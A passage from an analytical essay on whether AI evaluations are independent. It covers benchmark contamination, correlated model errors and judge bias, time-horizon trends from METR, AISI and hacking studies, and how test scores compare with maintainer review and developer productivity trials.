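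The best remedy is a new set of tasks. For the coding benchmark DeepSWE, designers wrote the problems from scratch and never added them to the public projects, which Epoch AI notes limits contamination. But developers can still prepare for the benchmark once it is known. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports that on modified versions of 89 DeepSWE tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made some tasks harder, so overfitting needn't explain the whole drop. Kimi scored higher than DeepSeek on both versions.

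Research on image recognition also suggests that inflated scores can leave rankings mostly intact. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) describes studies in which researchers collected new test images using the original procedure. Performance on the old and new test sets was closely related, even though researchers had reused the old sets for years.

Software that looks for contamination is a weaker remedy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Samuel, Zhou and Zou, 2026) found that detection methods agreed poorly with each other.

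### Training on tasks that resemble the tests

Scores on several benchmarks can also rise together without leaked questions. Mehta and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the coding model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks in the formats of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. They found no overlap between these tasks and any benchmark task, but the model's score rose on all six benchmarks they tested. It gained 4.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 14.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On SWE-Marathon, which tests the ability to build complete software systems, it improved from one success in 20 to five in 20.

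All six gains came from one short training run on coding tasks, but someone who saw only these scores might count them as six separate signs of greater general ability.

The model may still have learned something useful. Before training, its median failed attempt on DeepSWE already passed 86% of the target tests, and afterwards it seemed better at completing tasks. It also improved in two harnesses that the training hadn't used. The researchers work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks, and they ran the trained model only once on each benchmark.

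Researchers can find out how far such gains extend by testing models on material increasingly unlike the training tasks. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) did this with five sets of 80 problems. Two small models improved on the problems closest in meaning to their training data, but the gains shrank as the problems grew less similar and became losses on the least similar set.

Changing who builds the tests also helps. *WorkWorlds* (2026) gave agents eight office tasks, either in a simulated company built before anyone wrote the tasks or with materials that experts had selected for each task. Agents found the evidence more often with the selected materials, which raised the pass rate from 68.0% in the existing company to 76.7%. The gain differed between agents, so the choice of builder changed the gaps between their scores.

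### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models give the same wrong answer surprisingly often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) took multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often they had picked the same wrong answer. This excludes agreement that comes from both being right.

| Source | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If models guessed |
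|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Both sources use questions from MMLU, so they aren't fully separate replications. A third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, also showed correlated errors. Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

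Random guessing sets too low a baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 70% of mistaken models choose one wrong option, 20% another and 10% the third, two unrelated models that are both wrong will match 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). Much of the agreement on HELM could therefore come from the questions rather than from similar training.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy:

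similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions should agree on about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

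One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity between models rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason for the trend.

Faulty answer keys could account for some shared errors. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have the wrong key. A model that scores 60% has 400 marked errors, and at most 30 of them come from the key. A model that scores 95% has only 50 marked errors, and 30 of those could be correct answers. Two very accurate models would then share many marked errors on questions they both answered correctly. Before treating shared errors as shared blind spots, researchers should have people recheck a sample of them.

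### Judges that favour related models

When a language model grades free-text answers, its own errors affect the scores. If it makes the same factual error as the model under test, it will mark the false answer as correct.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models also tend to resemble the judges more, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after allowing for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers correct for its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% against 41%.

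A judge from another company may still favour the model it grades, because developers often train models on text written by other models. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured "student" models trained on data from a model related to the judge.

Many evaluators use panels of judges so that individual biases cancel, and researchers can measure how correlated the judges' errors are in these panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, took nine judges' verdicts on how pairs of sentences relate and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels on the task of choosing the better of two responses.

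| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent errors would have made that rate about 0.02%. Some of those questions are ambiguous, but even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent ones. Keeping one judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.9. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

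Ignoring the correlation between judges' votes can change a conclusion. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of responses and tested whether one side was significantly better. In one category of questions, 28% of the draws gave a significant result only under the assumption that every judge's vote was independent.

A larger effective number doesn't guarantee better verdicts. The mixed panel of 11 had more independent information than the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the smaller panel. Evaluators need judges that are both accurate and independent, and they can measure both qualities by having people mark a random sample of the same answers. This will also reveal any blind spot that all the judges share, unless the people marking the sample have it too.

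### Related models count as fewer cases

Related models provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones, even if the tests are perfect. Models from different developers can be related, since some developers build on another developer's base model or train on its output. The formula for the effective number gives an idea of how much this reduces the evidence.

Suppose 60 models come from 12 families of five, and scores within a family correlate at 0.9 on each of two benchmarks. For estimating the correlation between the benchmarks, the relevant within-family correlation is roughly 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, because the family resemblance has to appear on both. The 60 models then provide about as much information as 60/(1 + 4 × 0.81), or 14, unrelated models. If the benchmarks correlate at 0.6, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.10–0.86, compared with 0.41–0.74 for 60 unrelated models.

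Linguists have the same problem because languages also share ancestors. *Computational Typology* (2025) examined an apparent link between the number of distinct sounds in a language and its number of speakers. The link disappeared among individual languages once the analysis accounted for their family tree.

AI researchers can resample whole model families when they estimate uncertainty, as Desai and colleagues did, or keep only one model from each family. Where developers don't disclose a model's ancestry, methods such as *PhyloLM* (2024), which infers a family tree of language models, may help. Adjusting for size or release date doesn't solve the problem of shared ancestry, since two models of the same size and date can still be closely related.

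### Agreement among climate models

Climate scientists often cite agreement between models as a reason for confidence in a prediction. But the models share code, as well as simplifying assumptions about processes too small to simulate directly, such as cloud formation. Wendy Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, asked when agreement would show that a prediction is probably true or justify more confidence in it. She called her findings disappointing because she could not draw either conclusion from agreement between the models of the time.

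Her conclusion is only about agreement, so there could still be other evidence that a prediction is right. Some philosophers argue that agreement is stronger evidence when observations separately support the models' assumptions. Dethier thinks the problem is the appeal to agreement, not the models, and expects other ways of using the models to be more informative.

AI evaluators can apply that advice more easily than climate scientists can, because they can write new tasks this month and see whether the same systems still do best. Nobody can yet check a prediction about the climate of 2100. But AI developers can train their systems for any test they know about, whereas the atmosphere doesn't change in response to climate models.

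### How to judge the independence of two evaluations

1. State the claim that both evaluations support, and list the mistakes that would make both support it wrongly. Following Schupbach, ask whether the second evaluation would probably have given a different result if the first had made each mistake.

2. Search for identical and adapted questions. Remove them or, if one benchmark is a revision of the other, count the two as one.

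3. Compare how each evaluation was made: who wrote the tasks, which harness and judge it used, and whether the answers have the same format, which had a large effect in Desai and colleagues' data. Ask developers whether they trained on either benchmark or on tasks modelled on it.

4. Have people mark the same random sample of answers that the automatic scorers marked. This gives each scorer's error rate and the correlation between their errors, though it can't reveal a fault in the tasks themselves.

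5. Group the AI systems into families before calculating how uncertain the correlation is.

6. Rewrite some tasks in one evaluation and run it again. If the systems keep their order, memorized answers are a less likely explanation for the agreement.

7. Report the effective number as a range if r is uncertain. With r anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5, two evaluations are worth between 1.8 and 1.3 independent ones.

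## Do time horizons agree across unrelated task suites?

Benchmark scores have no common unit, so two benchmarks can agree only on a ranking or a pattern of correlations. Time horizons are all measured in minutes of human work, so two task suites can also agree or disagree on a value, which is closer to Perrin's case.

### Six sets of horizons

Three sets come from METR. Its original suite had 170 software and research tasks. In January 2026 METR dropped 15 of them, revised others and added 73. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, estimated horizons for nine existing benchmarks in fields such as contest mathematics, computer use and self-driving.

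The remaining three sets cover hacking. Sean Peters, a software engineer, tested models on five hacking suites in mid-2025 and paid for the work himself. This led to Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit that published a larger study in 2026 with seven existing suites and ten security professionals. Clark's *Import AI 452* quotes the study's main results, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives its token budget. The third set comes from AISI, which used hacking tasks from its own suite.

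| Suite | Source of human times | Limit on the AI system | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, original | Mostly timed professionals, about 24 of 170 tasks estimated | Enough computing for results to level off | Claude Opus 4.5: 4.8 hours | 6.4 months since 2019, 3.6 since 2024 |
| METR, January 2026 | Timed professionals, 29% of tasks estimated | No change announced | Claude Opus 4.5: 5.3 hours | 4.3 months since 2023, 2.9 since 2024 |
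| METR, nine benchmarks | Annotations, demonstrations and estimates | Varies by leaderboard | 50 to over 200 minutes in software and reasoning | 2 to 6 months in software and reasoning |
| Peters | Competition times for one suite, mostly AI-assisted estimates for the rest | 15 or 25 tool calls on longer tasks | Best models: 6 minutes | 5 months since 2019 |
| Lyptus Research | Timings and estimates from ten professionals | 2 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.6: 3.2 hours | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
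| AISI | Timed experts for over a third of tasks, estimates for the rest | 2.5 million tokens | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 16 minutes at 80% success | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

The horizons are for different systems and dates, and AISI's is for 80% success, so they can't be ranked against each other. The doubling times are easier to compare, and for trends starting in 2024 they range from about 3 to 6 months.

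That range implies very different growth over two years. A horizon that doubles every 2.9 months grows about 300-fold, while one that doubles every 5.7 months grows about 19-fold.

### Horizons from published scores

METR's usual method requires each system's result on each task, but many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage. Where METR had results for individual tasks, or for groups such as easy, medium and hard, it fitted both the horizon and the slope β, which is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It also accounted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

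When a benchmark reports only an overall score, METR can't estimate both the horizon and the slope, because a long horizon with a gentle slope can give the same score as a shorter horizon with a steep one. For those benchmarks, METR assumed a slope (β) of about 0.6, the average on its own suite, and searched for the horizon that reproduced the score. With that slope, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 1.8.

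The assumption affects the estimated growth of time horizons as well as their level. For example, the best score on a hypothetical benchmark whose tasks all take people 10 minutes might rise from 50% to 90% in a year.

| Slope (β) | Horizon at a score of 50% | Horizon at a score of 90% | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 minutes | 27 hours | 1.6 months |
| 0.6 | 10 minutes | 2.1 hours | 3.3 months |
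| 1.2 | 10 minutes | 36 minutes | 6.6 months |

The same scores give a doubling time from 1.6 to 6.6 months, depending on the slope used. Using METR's slope for someone else's benchmark therefore makes that benchmark's doubling time partly dependent on the METR result it is compared with.

METR tested the shortcut on benchmarks where it also had detailed results. On METR's own tasks, the shortcut's horizons were within a factor of two of those from the usual method, and mostly within 25%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the real slope is much steeper than 0.6, and the shortcut overestimated how fast the horizon grew.

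Time horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were all between 50 and just over 200 minutes, and doubled every 2 to 6 months. The best horizons for computer use, as of March 2025, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind. Poor tools may explain some of that gap. In OSWorld, where models work from screenshots, 75% of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks. However, models also did poorly on WebArena, where they could read the page's underlying structure instead.

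Self-driving improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR measured it by the time between failures of Tesla's software, which isn't quite the same kind of measure as the others. No field that METR examined showed growth clearly slower than exponential.

Video understanding gave no usable time horizon. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under 2 minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its accuracy would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. Video length is also a poor measure of how long a person would need to answer, because a person can skip to the relevant part. METR also ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks the relevant segments, and the length of those segments made little or no difference to its accuracy.

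METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if β is below 0.25 for more than half the models. This is sensible, since a horizon means little where longer tasks aren't harder, but it limits the agreement to fields where length is a good guide to difficulty. METR also warns that people may publish benchmarks mainly in fields where progress is about to come, in which case the sample would contain too many fast-moving fields.

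### Why growth can match when horizons differ

Suppose a system's horizon on suite B depends on its horizon on suite A like this:

H_B = c × (H_A)^k

Taking logarithms gives

log₂ H_B = log₂ c + k × log₂ H_A

If the best horizon on A doubles every D months, log₂ H_A rises by 1/D each month and log₂ H_B rises by k/D, so the doubling time on B is D/k. This does not depend on the constant c, so two equal doubling times show that k is 1 but do not determine c.

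Different errors affect c and k. If the people who set the human times for suite B work twice as fast as those for suite A, every horizon on B halves, which changes c. A token budget that lowers scores only on long tasks changes k, because it shortens the horizons of the best systems more than those of the weak ones.

METR puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Lyptus puts it at 3.2 hours. If Lyptus's horizons were always the same fraction of METR's, that fraction would be 0.27 and the two doubling times would match. But since 2024, horizons have doubled every 2.9 months on METR's January suite and every 5.7 months on Lyptus's, so Lyptus's horizon grows roughly as the square root of METR's. At those rates, the two horizons would have been equal at around 50 minutes, and when METR's reached 48 hours, Lyptus's would be only 6.4 hours.

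Neither doubling time is precise enough to support that forecast. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80%-success time horizons since late 2024, and using that figure would raise k to about 0.7. Opus 4.6 also lies above Lyptus's trend line, so 5.7 months may understate recent growth in hacking.

The closest match in growth rates is between AISI and METR. For models since late 2024, measured at 80% success, AISI estimates a doubling time of 4.7 months and METR estimates 4.2. Leaving out any single model moves AISI's figure to between 4.1 and 5.0, so the choice of models could account for the difference. The match is recent, because AISI's estimate in November 2025 was 8 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above the 4.7-month trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a one-off jump.

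### What moves the horizon of a single system

Lyptus's horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the token budget increased from 2 million to 10 million. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary, says the second measurement involved re-running the tasks the model had failed.

A second try at failed tasks would help even without extra tokens. If all attempts were independent, a task with a 29% chance of success on one try would have a 50% chance over two. With METR's slope of 0.6, that would lengthen a horizon from 3.1 hours to about 8.6. But real attempts are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, all of a system's runs on a task ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Luck therefore probably explains only part of the rise, and re-running the failed tasks with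 the old token budget would show how much.

Other evidence suggests that the token budget matters. In AISI's simulated attacks on small networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. METR's original tests, by contrast, gave models enough computing for their results to level off. Comparing METR's 12 hours with Lyptus's 3.2 hours therefore mixes the difference between software and hacking tasks with a difference in budget.

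The next table shows how much other changes moved the time horizon of one system. AISI's result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an 80% horizon, so including it requires converting it to a 50% horizon, which is about five times longer if METR's slope is used.

| System | One measurement | Another measurement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | METR: 12 hours | Lyptus: 3.2 hours | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Lyptus, 10 million tokens: 10.5 hours | Lyptus, 2 million tokens: 3.1 hours | 3.4 |
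| GPT-4 (November 2023) | METR, original: 8.5 minutes | METR, January 2026: 3.6 minutes | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 | METR, January 2026: 214 minutes | METR, original: 138 minutes | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | METR, original: 122 minutes | AISI, converted: about 79 minutes | 1.5 |

Changing the budget moved a horizon almost as much as switching from software tasks to hacking tasks. METR's revision of its task suite moved horizons by up to a factor of 2.4, even though the old and new suites share 155 tasks, some of them revised. The revision lowered older models' horizons and raised newer models' horizons, so it changed k as well as c, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

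METR changed its test software at the same time, but that seems to have mattered less. On the original tasks, the new software changed Sonnet 4.5's time horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270. METR's error ranges are so wide (170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the newer suite) that a ratio of 1.5 between two estimates isn't evidence of disagreement. AISI's and METR's estimates for Sonnet 4.5 match closely, but this isn't strong evidence of agreement, because an estimate of 40 minutes or 4 hours would also have fallen inside or near METR's range.

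### Whose minutes?

Perrin's methods shared a unit that meant the same thing in every experiment, but how many minutes of human work a task takes depends on who does it. METR usually timed professionals who were new to the task, while SWE-bench Verified uses estimates for engineers who already know the code. METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on MATH, a set of competition problems, and estimated times for another mathematics benchmark from the length of the exam and his own experience of taking it.

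Peters's longest tasks came from hacking competitions, where the human time is how long the first team took to solve the problem. The winners are among the best in the world and often work in teams, which could explain much of the tenfold gap between his 6 minutes and METR's roughly 60 at the time. Peters also suggests that the fields really differ, because one wrong step can ruin an attack without any hint of what went wrong, while a programmer usually gets an error message.

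Peters's later work makes the measurement explanation more plausible. For a follow-up, he and Jack Payne proposed several runs per task, time estimates from a professional, and tasks based on real vulnerabilities. The Lyptus study kept all five original suites, added two more, and found a time horizon of 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6. To go from 6 minutes in June 2025 to 3.2 hours in February 2026, the horizon would have had to double every 1.6 months, but the Lyptus doubling time since 2024 is 5.7 months. Following that trend back from Opus 4.6 gives over an hour for June 2025, about twelve times Peters's figure.

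Even allowing for Opus 4.6 being above the trend, most of that gap must come from the change in method. The growth rates also differ. For models since 2019, Peters's doubling time is 5 months and the Lyptus figure is 9.8 months. METR's researchers expected errors in the human times to distort horizons more than trends, but both differed between these two studies.

### Whether time measures difficulty

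A horizon turns ability into minutes, and the conversion can fail even when the minutes are accurate. Nguyen and Fithian list five questions for any scale of this kind:

1. Are the tasks representative of the real tasks people care about?
2. Can one ability for each system and one difficulty for each task describe the results?
3. Does human time have the same meaning on every task, and did researchers measure it well?
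4. Does human time predict which tasks the systems will fail?
5. Does the same multiple of human time represent the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale?

They assume the first three and test the last two on METR's tasks. The time a task takes humans is a good predictor of success over the whole range, but not between 2 and 30 minutes, where the success rate is nearly flat.

The flat stretch makes growth rates harder to compare. Going from 2 to 30 minutes takes only a small gain in ability, but on a chart of horizons it would be almost four doublings and look like rapid progress. If hacking tasks had a flat stretch between 1 and 8 hours instead, the jump would come later on that suite. The two suites could then have different doubling times in the same year even though the systems had improved equally at both kinds of work.

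Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve moved some horizons outside METR's 95% intervals, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The rescaled abilities from the same statistical model still match METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), probably because each ability estimate uses all the tasks and the flat stretch affects only some of them.

Neither ability estimates nor time horizons are ideal for comparing suites. Ability estimates don't depend on a linear relationship between time and difficulty, but they have no common scale across suites. Horizons are all expressed in minutes, which makes them comparable only if the conversion to minutes works on both suites.

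*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of work. Clark reports that the study used about 3,000 text-based tasks from a range of occupations and 17,000 evaluations by workers who do those tasks. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the length of task on which leading models succeeded half the time rose from 3 or 4 hours to a week. At 70% success, that length rose from one minute to one hour.

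Those figures imply a very gentle slope. At the end of the period, success was 70% on one-hour tasks and still 50% on one-week tasks. If a week means 40 hours of work, β is about 0.16, roughly a quarter of METR's 0.6 and below the 0.25 that METR requires for a meaningful horizon.

The doubling time is still almost the same as the one AISI calculated from METR's data. The horizon grew from 3.5 to 40 hours in 15 months, which is 3.5 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. But the models improved much less than on METR's tasks. With a β of 0.16, their success on a 3.5-hour task would have risen from 50% to 64%, whereas with METR's slope the same increase in horizon would have raised it to 89%.

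Clark presents this study as support for METR's trend, while Nguyen and Fithian cite it as a case where human time predicts success poorly. Both descriptions fit the numbers, but the second matters more for the argument from agreement. A doubling time is the slope divided by the rate at which ability rises, so slow progress on a gentle slope can give the same doubling time as fast progress on a steep one. Matching doubling times are therefore evidence of equal progress only if the slopes also match. A gentle slope also makes the doubling time unstable. At 70% success, the same study implies a doubling time of 2.5 months.

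### The ceilings of the suites

A suite can measure a 50% horizon reliably only if the system fails a fair number of its tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". METR had human timings for only five of the suite's 31 tasks that take people at least 8 hours.

AISI's suite has six tasks of 8 hours or more, the longest taking 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. AISI can calculate time horizons for the newest models only because the limit lowers their success rates, which are otherwise too high to yield an estimate.

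When a system solves nearly all of a suite's tasks, its estimated time horizon depends heavily on the assumed slope, β. Suppose a system solves 95% of 8-hour tasks and the suite has nothing longer. Its 50% horizon would be 240 hours with a β of 0.6, but 62 hours with a β of 1. Two suites with different assumed slopes could therefore yield horizons four times apart for a system that did equally well on both, or the same horizon for systems that differ considerably.

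The best systems of spring 2026 had already reached the top of both METR's and AISI's task suites, which limits how much new evidence of agreement these suites can provide. The comparisons that are still informative mostly involve older models. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR stopped adding to its chart after Mythos in May. They also warn that longer tasks, if researchers manage to write them, may not follow the nearly linear relationship between time and difficulty.

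### How independent the studies are

All the hacking studies took their method from METR, and they tested many of the same systems. Peters and Lyptus also share five suites and a lead researcher. Joel Becker, a METR researcher and co-author of METR's original paper, donated to the follow-up project and commented on its statistics, according to its grant page, Manifund's *Evaluating model attack selection and offensive cyber horizons*. This makes Lyptus less independent of METR than its separate name suggests, but it is no reason to doubt the results.

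Another apparent replication depends on METR's measurements. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of tasks from several benchmarks using only data on which models had solved them. They then used METR's human completion times to convert difficulty into minutes, and each additional unit of difficulty multiplied the time by about 2.26. They found a doubling time of about 6 months, which they describe as an independent reproduction of METR's trend.

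The study adds new evidence by using the converted difficulties to predict human times on hacking tasks that the conversion had not used. Of these predictions, 92.3% were between half and twice the recorded time. This suggests that METR's link between time and difficulty extends beyond its own suite, although the test included only tasks that at least one model had solved. The 6-month doubling time is weaker evidence, because an error in METR's human times would carry over into it. The horizon lengths didn't match well. Liu and colleagues gave the best system a horizon of about 2 hours and ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, while METR's horizon for Opus 4.5 was about 5 hours.

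AISI is the most independent of METR because it is a government institute with its own tasks and experts, so a badly written METR task or a slow METR contractor can't affect its results. But both organisations fit similar curves to similar systems and depend on estimates for most of their longest tasks. If experts tend to overestimate how long multi-day work takes, recent systems' horizons will be too long and growth will look too fast on both suites. The match between 4.7 and 4.2 months wouldn't reveal that error, but timing more people on the long tasks would.

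The shared method doesn't by itself explain why software and hacking have similar growth rates. METR's trend lines use only models that beat every earlier one, so they can only go up, but they can rise at very different rates. The doubling time was about 3 months for contest mathematics and 20 months for self-driving.

A general capability could explain why they are close, but so could overlap between the two fields or training aimed at both. Computer use is less similar to either field, and its time horizon grew at a comparable rate, but METR had to assume the slope for the computer-use benchmarks. Results for individual tasks on those benchmarks would show whether the rate is real, and METR lists them first among the experiments it would like to see.

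## Do test scores agree with expert review and results at work?

Most of the comparisons so far are between two automatically scored tests, so a weakness of automatic scoring would affect both. Reviewing an AI system's work and timing the people who use it are subject to different errors, because a reviewer who reads the code doesn't rely on the scoring program, and the time a job takes doesn't depend on how lenient the reviewer is. Software is a good source of this evidence because programmers already review each other's changes and keep dated records of them.

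When test scores, expert review and results at work disagree, they may be measuring different things, one of them may be biased, or the AI may have been tested under different conditions.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

People usually propose changes to an open-source project's code through pull requests. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, reads each request and decides whether to merge it. SWE-bench Verified counts a fix as correct if it passes the tests that came with the original human fix, with no maintainer review.

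METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with expert review on 18 tasks from two large projects, which had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its changes and found none that a project could merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the human-written tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong.

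The 38% is close to what METR's time horizons predict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, so with METR's usual slope it should succeed on about 44% of tasks that take 1.3 hours. Two unrelated sets of automated tests therefore gave similar estimates of the system's capability, but people reading its code would have sent every change back.

That study was small, and its reviewers didn't work on the projects. METR (2026) then recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged.

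The published figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 56% of attempts, and that maintainers accepted about 37% of the changes that passed. But the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, all of which had originally been merged, so expert review is noisy too. METR corrected for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, and the corrected rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores.

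The correction assumes that whatever led maintainers to reject good human changes affected AI changes equally. It could favour the humans, since a maintainer might recognise a change that is already in the project. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the AI models.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes help to separate the three explanations. Some changes passed the tests without fixing the bug, or broke something else, so the tests were biased in the models' favour. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and in those cases the tests and the maintainers were measuring different things. Conditions also differed, because each model had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. Giving them the maintainers'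 comments and a second attempt would show how much of the gap comes from not being able to revise.

Tests can also be biased against a model. OpenAI points out that tests from a pull request can be too strict because their author wrote them to check one particular solution. METR checked for this by having maintainers review 31 changes, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The maintainers found valid changes for only one issue, so overly strict tests probably had little effect here.

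The same data give two time horizons for each model, depending on who decides what counts as success:

| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older version) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

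GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but joint last with the maintainers, who found its code much lower in quality than the Claude models' code. The order of five models is weak evidence, especially because METR had to extrapolate from tasks with a narrow range of lengths. The difference in level is much clearer, and METR considers it the only robust conclusion from these horizons.

It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR's data can't show whether the two sets of horizons differ by a constant factor, which would leave the doubling time unchanged. METR suspects that benchmarks of other professional work, such as GDPval-AA, have similar problems, but these reviews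 cover only software.

### What happened when experts used AI

In early 2025, METR tested how AI affected software developers' ordinary work. According to the programmer Simon Willison, 16 experienced developers chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

According to Kwa (2026), the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. On a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, a typical developer took 119 minutes with it but thought it had taken roughly 80. Both figures are for time spent on the same work, so the gap is probably due to bias in the self-reports. Developers may have judged the time by how hard the work felt.

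The slowdown is harder to reconcile with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of about an hour, since a system that capable should save an expert some time. But METR's human times came from people new to the code, while the developers in the trial knew their projects well. The developers also needed changes good enough to merge, not just to pass tests.

METR's researchers suggest that this second difference contributes to the slowdown, but by their own estimates it is an incomplete explanation. They judged that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make one of Claude's 15 changes mergeable, compared with 78 minutes for the original work. For the total to be 19% longer than 78 minutes, the developer would have to spend another 51 minutes giving instructions, waiting and reading the result. That is possible, and METR calls the 42 minutes a very rough estimate, made by people who could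 see the finished human solution. Screen recordings of how developers spend their time would be a better test than more benchmark scores.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 from the original trial and 47 new. The table shows how much developers' time changed when they could use AI, and negative numbers mean they were faster.

| Group | Change in time | Confidence interval |
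|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new numbers unreliable, although better tools are the obvious reason for the change. Many developers refused to join the study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to accept that condition. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

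Randomisation makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that people submit. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. Across all ten tasks, AI would save two hours out of ten, or 20%. If the developer withholds two of the four tasks where AI helps, the measured saving is one hour out of eight, or 12.5%. If the developer withholds all four, the measured saving is zero.

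*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that the missing tasks would have raised the average, although it can't show by how much. Developers who run several AI agents at once also can't easily say how long each task took, because they work on something else while an agent is busy.

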